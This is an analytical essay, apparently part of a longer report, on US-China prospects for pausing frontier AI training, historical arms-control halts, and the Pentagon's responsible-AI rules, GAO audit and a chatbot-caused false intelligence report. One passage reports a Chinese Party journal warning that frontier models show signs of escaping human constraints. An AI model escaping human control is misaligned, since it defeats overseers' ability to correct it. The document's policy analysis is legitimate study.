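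Any fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. If developers need a third as much computation each year for the same result, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years. A treaty could lower its threshold to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller clusters. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the AI race, propose a ban on training above 10^24 operations. About 300 H100s, which would fit in an ordinary server room, could do that in three months. The institute therefore proposes moving every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, which would require far more intrusion than any country has yet accepted for its computers.

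Secrecy may be the hardest problem for a defense department. The Pentagon would probably have to let foreigners near its own sites, including the classified national centers that Stanley wants to build, in return for American access to Chinese sites and honest reports from Chinese inspectors. Devices that reveal only whether a site is complying might help, but both governments would have to trust them.

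On this evidence, "virtually impossible" overstates the difficulty of verifying a halt to the largest conventional training runs, which inspectors could begin to check with existing methods if both governments let them in. The phrase is much closer to the truth for a halt meant to catch every dangerous project.

### China's stated position

Beijing rejected the American executives' slowdown proposal within days. Abdullahi (2026), in *China Fires Back at AI Slowdown Proposal Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting*, reports that it treated the proposal as another front in the technology rivalry. Amodei had made that reading easy, because the same essay warned of the grave danger of a Chinese lead. Since the plan was to slow down while keeping America ahead, Beijing's rejection is weak evidence about whether China would accept a halt on equal terms. It does support Sherman's premise about a unilateral pause,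 because Beijing did not offer to slow down in return.

The Chinese government is still worried about AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security published an essay that same weekend on six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. That risk differs from the letter's concerns, and a government that fears most for its own rule may want tight control of AI more than it wants less AI. But losing control of a powerful model would threaten the Communist Party too. *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (Digital Journal, 2026) quotes Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology hedge fund, telling AFP that the two countries have "more similarities than differences" on AI safety.

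Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in November 2026. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi publishes what the leadership wants officials to study, so the essay is good evidence that concern about existential risk has become respectable in Beijing, though it doesn't commit anyone to stopping AI development.

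On November 3, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If "whole life cycle" includes training, Beijing could soon have legal tools to halt a Chinese training run, though it could probably already do so by contacting the company directly.

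### The talks of autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Negotiators discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls those exchanges candid and constructive. By then, fear of catastrophic risks had pushed AI to the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

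Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25, when Stanley's remark about disarmament appeared in the press. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two sides had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement gave few details. Two days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

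None of this slows any training, but the incident channel is the part an agreed pause would need most, because inspectors will sometimes find innocent things that look suspicious. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a standing commission where each could raise doubts about the other's compliance with their missile treaties. A government that saw an undeclared cluster drawing 40 megawatts would want a similar forum to ask about it before it abandoned the pause.

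The channel was far from ready for that job. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The name was also unsettled. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, and only the White House's uses "super intelligence". A treaty limiting training runs would need much more exact definitions.

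Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release. These checks come nearest to a pause, since a system that failed would have to wait. China's public summary did not mention them.

On November 19 Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in two ways, both reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, AI may not act on its own in "major military actions". Under the second, a commander could approve an operation and leave the individual strikes to machines. A week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's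 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said American labs had to keep their lead. The two statements are consistent, because a rule on how armies use AI leaves both countries free to build it as fast as they can. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

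Neither government has offered to stop, so Sherman's premise has held up so far. The talks are evidence against the stronger claim that China will not accept any limit on AI, though both governments have so far accepted only limits that require them to give up little.

### Three earlier halts

Biologists agreed to pause some recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference. Nobody inspected laboratories, but researchers seem to have complied until about 150 people, including Soviet scientists, met there and settled the terms for resuming. The researchers were few and mostly knew one another, governments paid for their work, and Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. AI companies in 2023, by contrast, had investors expecting returns and rivals a few months behind.

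Asilomar also bound only scientists who worked openly. At about the same time, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug business and used the new genetic methods to develop weapons.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best historical support for Sherman's premise. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then enlarged its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspection system. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

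The Soviet Union kept going after the United States stopped, and it also cheated on an agreement. Many Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's decision could not reassure them because they had no way to check it, which is a problem for any unilateral pause meant to set an example.

Even so, Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons did the United States no obvious military harm. The country had nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers thought germs too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle. Some also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so stopping had a benefit whatever Moscow did. Followers in AI likewise learn from the leader. But no American official in 2026 thinks AI is of little military use, and being wrong about a rival would do much more harm. A secret AI program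 would be easier to detect, though, because 29,000 chips are harder to hide than a germ weapons program in a vaccine factory.

The third halt began with a unilateral pledge. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April, Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of this kind. More than 30 countries later made the same promise, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against it, but no country carried out such a test in the three years after the American pledge.

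The pledge may not have caused that restraint, since the tests were rare anyway and the debris endangers the tester's own satellites. The payoffs resemble those in the second table, where racing alone brings little benefit. The United States also gave up very little, because it had shot down a satellite in 2008 and knew it could do so again. A developer that skips a training run does not get the model. Anyone with a good radar can see a satellite break apart, but a country that made a similar pledge about AI training would have to admit inspectors before its rivals had much reason to believe it.

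## Whether the Pentagon can move fast and stay responsible

Demarest reported that Sherman, in the same St. Louis speech, argued the United States could gain an advantage from AI "correctly with our democratic values." He was not offering the race with China as a reason to drop safeguards. The letter asked for six months of safety work, and the department had less to gain from a pause if it could do its share of that work at full speed. Otherwise, Sherman's argument left out a drawback of refusing to pause.

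The published accounts do not record which values he meant. But the department already had written rules for "responsible AI", so readers can check what it had promised and how much of that it has done since.

### The rules in force in 2023

*Artificial Intelligence*, an audit the Government Accountability Office published on October 14, 2026, describes responsible AI as the Defense Department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, with the stated goal of speeding up adoption. The department reasoned that troops hesitate to use a system they don't trust, so good evidence that it works should get it into use sooner. On paper, the department therefore agreed with Sherman that speed and care go together.

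The rules start with five ethical principles, which the defense secretary adopted in February 2020:

- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI they build and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- Traceable: the staff involved understand the technology, and others can audit its data sources and methods.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
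- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and switch off a system that shows it.

The fourth principle fits generative AI badly because users can think of more uses for a chatbot than anyone can test in advance. A model that spots missile launchers in drone video has only one use, so engineers can test it on video they have already labeled.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary named six tenets, or areas of work, for putting the principles into practice. They include governance, troops' trust in AI, the workforce, and checking that requirements for new systems reflect the principles. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in June 2022 and broke the tenets into 64 "lines of effort", each assigned to an office. The CDAO writes the guidance, and the armed services, agencies and commands (the department's "components") carry it out with their own people and money.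 One of the first tasks was for each component to name someone to lead the work.

The department first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it on January 25, 2023, four months before Sherman's speech. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons. Developers must test them under realistic conditions and give operators controls they can readily understand. Most of the weapons need approval from three senior officials before development begins, and from senior officials again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems, such as ships' guns for stopping incoming missiles, are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

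### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, though many people read it that way. American diplomats have explained at the United Nations that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise that judgment when deciding how, when and where to use a weapon.

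Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy any air-defense radar they find in empty desert over the next hour. The commander has judged that no civilians are there, that the radars are lawful targets, and that an hour is short enough for this to stay true. That may well be an appropriate level of judgment even though the drones choose the individual targets, but it probably would not be if the same order covered a city.

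The directive does not specify how long a person must spend on a decision, or how much they must know about the machine's reasons. Time became a practical question in Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the military used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the department's account, people drew up the lists and AI had a smaller role. If each target needs half an hour of one person's attention, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or about 42 people working twelve-hour shifts. At 5,000 targets a day, a rate Kane and Chaudhry take from a book about Maven, the department would need more than 200 people. It could find that many, but the phrase "appropriate levels" does not require a commander to do so.

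The larger gap is that the directive governs only weapons, so it does not cover a chatbot that helps an analyst write an intelligence report. A human could make every decision to use force, in full compliance with the directive, based on information that a model got wrong.

### Which rules still apply

All of these documents remained in place in late 2026. GAO still treats the 2020 principles as the basis of responsible AI and the 2022 pathway as the source of the offices' duties. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 CRS study, finds the same emphasis in the department's strategy documents, under which AI supports personnel while military leaders and other authorized people make the decisions.

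Directive 3000.09 also appears to be in force. OpenAI's agreement with the department, which the company published in part around the end of February 2026, cites the directive's January 2023 text. Congress requires the department to report any change to the directive within 30 days, so a repeal would be hard to hide. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, so the directive will soon have more to govern.

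But the January 2026 AI strategy left the older rules weaker. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to make sure all existing AI policy guidance "aligns with the directives laid out in this memorandum." He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The five principles, the pathway and Directive 3000.09 are all department policy, so the board could in principle waive them. The laws of war still bind the United States whatever the board decides.

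### What Martell was afraid of

Martell told the Baltimore audience in May 2023 that generative AI scared him to death. He feared that people would trust the technology "without the providers of the service building in the right safeguards" and without any means for the department to validate it. According to DefenseScoop, he did not share the worry of Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that something like Skynet, the hostile computer network in the Terminator films, was coming.

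His explanation was that a language model "does not reason" but writes so fluently that people take it for an authority and act on its answers. As an example of missing context, he described a reporter who had posed as a 13-year-old girl about to go on a date with a 45-year-old man, and said ChatGPT kept giving her cheerful advice.

Martell's description of the technology is now badly out of date. The models of 2026 work through long problems and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. His fear is much less dated, and progress may even have made it more serious. Someone who has checked 200 answers and found nothing wrong is unlikely to check the next one carefully. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Kane and Chaudhry think articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets encourage it.

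### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the military nearly acted on a mistake of the kind Martell had described. CNN revealed the episode on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

The incident began with an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, a regional headquarters for special operations forces. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarizes the CNN story, the analyst asked a chatbot to analyze the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot misidentified some of the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help produce an intelligence report, which said the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The report circulated across the military and caused immediate alarm.

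Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's story, which says armed Americans were preparing to board and military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military then called off the boarding.

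The account rests on four unnamed sources, and parts of it on fewer. Two described the preparations to board, two described the planes, and only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP news agency story, notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. People who tell reporters about a secret mistake may want to slow AI adoption or embarrass a rival office. Still, four sources agreeing on the outline is decent evidence that something like this happened.

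"Almost started a war" is harder to accept. The United States has stopped a Chinese ship on bad intelligence before, without using AI. In July 1993, American officials accused the container ship Yinhe of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy followed it, and the ship sat at sea for about three weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. China was furious and demanded an apology, which Washington refused, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding in 2026, in the middle of a war and with a much stronger China, would have been riskier, but it would not have made war certain.

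### Whether the check worked

A defender of the department can point out that the safeguard worked. People reviewed the intelligence before anyone used force, found the mistake, and had the authority to stop. Intelligence reports were wrong long before chatbots existed, which is why the military has reviews. On this view, the ship incident is an example of what Sherman promised.

The timing makes that hard to accept in full. The mistake would have been easiest to catch at the analyst's desk, where someone who knew about nuclear equipment could have read the cargo list. Instead, it got through every stage until planes were in the air. The officials about to act on the report also seem not to have known that AI had helped write it. Had they known, they could have asked about it at the start. The department's own "traceable" principle calls for auditable sources and methods, but the officials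 learned that AI had been used only at the last moment.

The late check also depended on the operation being fairly slow. A cargo ship takes hours or days to reach, which leaves time to reconsider. If the same analyst had sent a similar report about a missile launcher that might drive away in ten minutes, officials might not have had time to look into it. The department counts shortening the time between a report and an attack as progress, but doing so also leaves less time to find mistakes like this one.

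The problem is worse when analysts are looking for something rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cargo list in 10,000 includes parts for nuclear weapons, and that a chatbot catches 99 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 lists, it will flag about 101, of which one is real. An analyst who knows that the tool is "99 percent accurate" could easily believe an alarm that has a 1 percent chance of being right. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flagged the list, that chance would rise to about half. Another chatbot may not be independent, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

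The ship episode is a single case, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen. Somebody caught that mistake, and reporters would have a harder time learning about any that went unnoticed. The episode also can't show that AI has made intelligence worse overall, because there is no published count of errors by analysts working without AI.

A much deadlier failure in the same war, a late-February missile strike on an Iranian school that killed an estimated 120 children, points to a different weakness. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, which found two central failures: someone missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and the military's systems did not share information with each other. The military hopes that AI will close such gaps. That is reasonable, since language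 models are good at searching old notes, and it's a fair argument for adopting at least that use faster. But the model would have to search the right records, and somebody would have to read what it finds.

### The 2026 audit

The GAO audit is the best evidence on whether the department has put its rules into practice. Auditors worked on it from September 2024 to October 2026 and found a program that still existed but had too few people to do what the department had planned.

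The CDAO's responsible AI division had three people in February 2026. A 2023 memo had authorized ten, including an AI ethicist, Bot Mutiny reports. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring after its move in August 2025. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, adds that GAO found the staff shortage had kept the CDAO from taking further steps. In April 2026, 29 of the pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, nearly four years after it came out.

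The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including a toolkit for using generative AI responsibly. Officials from four components told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during that time. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others had done as it built its own oversight structure. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter defining responsibilities or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again."

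GAO also surveyed ten components about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results in most detail:

| Question about the selected use of AI | Answers from ten components |
|---|---|
| Had the component set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in its guidance? | 9 had |
| Had it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | 7 had |
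| Would someone continuously monitor the system's output after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Had the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Did any of the system's requirements match the responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

The last row is the most worrying. Engineers build and test a system against its requirements, so a principle missing from the requirements may have little effect on the finished product, however many oversight bodies exist. Two comments in the survey also relate to Martell's fear. The Marine Corps reported that the responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the most dangerous work takes place. The Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models provided too little information about their data or algorithms. Martell described the same inability to validate models in 2023.

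The sample is small, and GAO cautioned that the results do not describe the whole department. In February 2026 officials counted 378 uses of AI and thought the true number was higher. The components answered the survey in the summer of 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and Hegseth signed his strategy, so it can't show how either affected oversight. The Trump administration is not solely responsible for the neglect, since the council stopped meeting in late 2024, while President Biden was still in office.

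GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email, but neither was complete in late October, and GAO had set no deadline. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier audit with the same short title, found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. GAO's older recommendations on the AI workforce and on collaboration were still open in May 2026, which gives some reason to doubt that the department will carry out the new ones. GAO now wants Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out the older ones.

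### How the January strategy treats risk

Understaffing might be an accident of reorganization, but the AI strategy deliberately prioritizes speed. In the memo from the Department of War (2026), under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth gave officials the rule that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Hegseth did not define "alignment". To AI researchers, a model is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend. Read that way, his sentence means that the department should field models that may sometimes do something else. To a bureaucrat, alignment means getting offices and policies to agree. Elsewhere in the memo, Hegseth uses the word in this second sense, calling for policy guidance that "aligns" with his orders. The sentence comes in a passage on learning quickly and measuring how fast units adopt AI, which fits either meaning. Most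 readers in the AI field will assume the technical meaning, so the department has good reason to clarify which one he meant.

On either reading, the comparison is too general to guide a decision. An official considering two more weeks of tests needs to know what harm the delay would do and what the tests might catch. The tests are probably not worth the delay for software that formats slides, but they might be for software that reads cargo lists in a war zone. Even if moving too slowly is the greater danger overall, a particular model can still need another two weeks.

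Sherman reasoned similarly when he weighed a pause against losing ground to China. But in Baltimore he had also urged officials to "be smart" about decisions with real consequences, and Hegseth's memo has little of that caution. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate blockers, along with contracting and hiring, and wants officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war." Some tests are slow for no good reason, and a board that removes those would be useful. But the memo doesn't explain how the board should distinguish them from the tests that find dangerous faults.

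Hegseth also gave "responsible AI" a new emphasis, under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The department is to avoid models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose developers' policies restrict lawful military uses. The CDAO was to set benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. Truthfulness is part of reliability, but a model could meet both conditions and still misread a ship's manifest. The passage omits testing, human judgment and the ability to switch a system off, the parts of the 2020 principles most likely to prevent an accident.

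### Whether speed and safeguards conflict

In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) make the best recent case for Sherman's view. Radha Iyengar Plumb had been CDAO, and Michael Horowitz had worked on autonomy policy as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. They call the choice between faster adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". They argue that the side that adopts AI widely will win the race, and that worries about military AI often slow adoption because people don't know about the department's existing rules on human oversight and accountability.

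Their main example is a program to connect the military's command centers so they can share and analyze data. It had drawn widespread criticism until the CDAO's office put operators, engineers and senior leaders to work on it together. They had a basic working version in 18 months and were using it around the world six months later. Plumb and Horowitz credit new technology and new ways of working together, and they describe the resulting tools as validated, accurate and transparent. If they are right, the software's future users helped make it faster to build and safer to use.

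Plumb used to run the office whose loss of rank the article criticizes, so she was hardly a neutral judge of its record. The argument also depends on the safeguards being real. In August 2025 the two could write that the Trump administration had embraced the department's guardrails. The strategy memo followed five months later, and in October 2026 the audit showed how few people were working on those guardrails. Neither document refutes the idea that careful testing can speed adoption, but they do show that the department has been reluctant to commit resources to that testing.

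Kane and Chaudhry are more worried about what the department has dismantled, though they think many of the barriers were "long overdue for removal" and call clearing them "necessary, but insufficient." Chaudhry has led national security work at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, but the two ask in the article for better evaluation rather than a halt.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the old system suited software that did one job and stayed the same, because the department could test it once and use it for years. Generative models do many jobs and change constantly, so the department needs to keep testing them. But it has removed old checks before building enough new ones. On May 1 it raised the number of companies cleared to supply frontier AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry found no matching growth in the staff, tools or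 legal capacity to evaluate what they supply. A presidential memorandum of June 5 made "assurance", meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. The memorandum called for new models within about a month but named no office to do the assurance work and directed no money to it.

Kane and Chaudhry support their warning with a 2025 test in which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures are a poor guide to the ones troops use now. But the wide range still shows that one model's good record on one task is weak evidence of how well another model will do, or how well any model will do on another task. Somebody has to test each use, and 30 days is not long to do that when users keep finding new uses.

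The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Kane and Chaudhry also think that haste can undermine adoption, because operators who learn from experience that a model fails will stop using it. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Oliverio much the same: "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI." The main dispute is over time and money. Good testing may save time over several years, but it takes time up front, and under the strategy officials report every month on how fast they deploy.

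Some officers see both the risks and the benefits of AI. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, was among the uniformed leaders urging caution in May, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that in August he credited AI-aided intelligence analysis with enabling missions that would have been impossible years ago. The analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship worked for the kind of forces Bradley's command trains and equips.

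Sherman's claim is therefore plausible as a description of what the department could do. It had sensible principles before he spoke, and the program that Plumb and Horowitz describe suggests that its staff can build useful tools quickly without ignoring those principles. Doing so more widely would mean filling seven vacancies, giving a council a charter and requiring analysts to label reports written with AI. These steps would take very little of a budget of nearly a trillion dollars, and none would require anyone to stop training a model.
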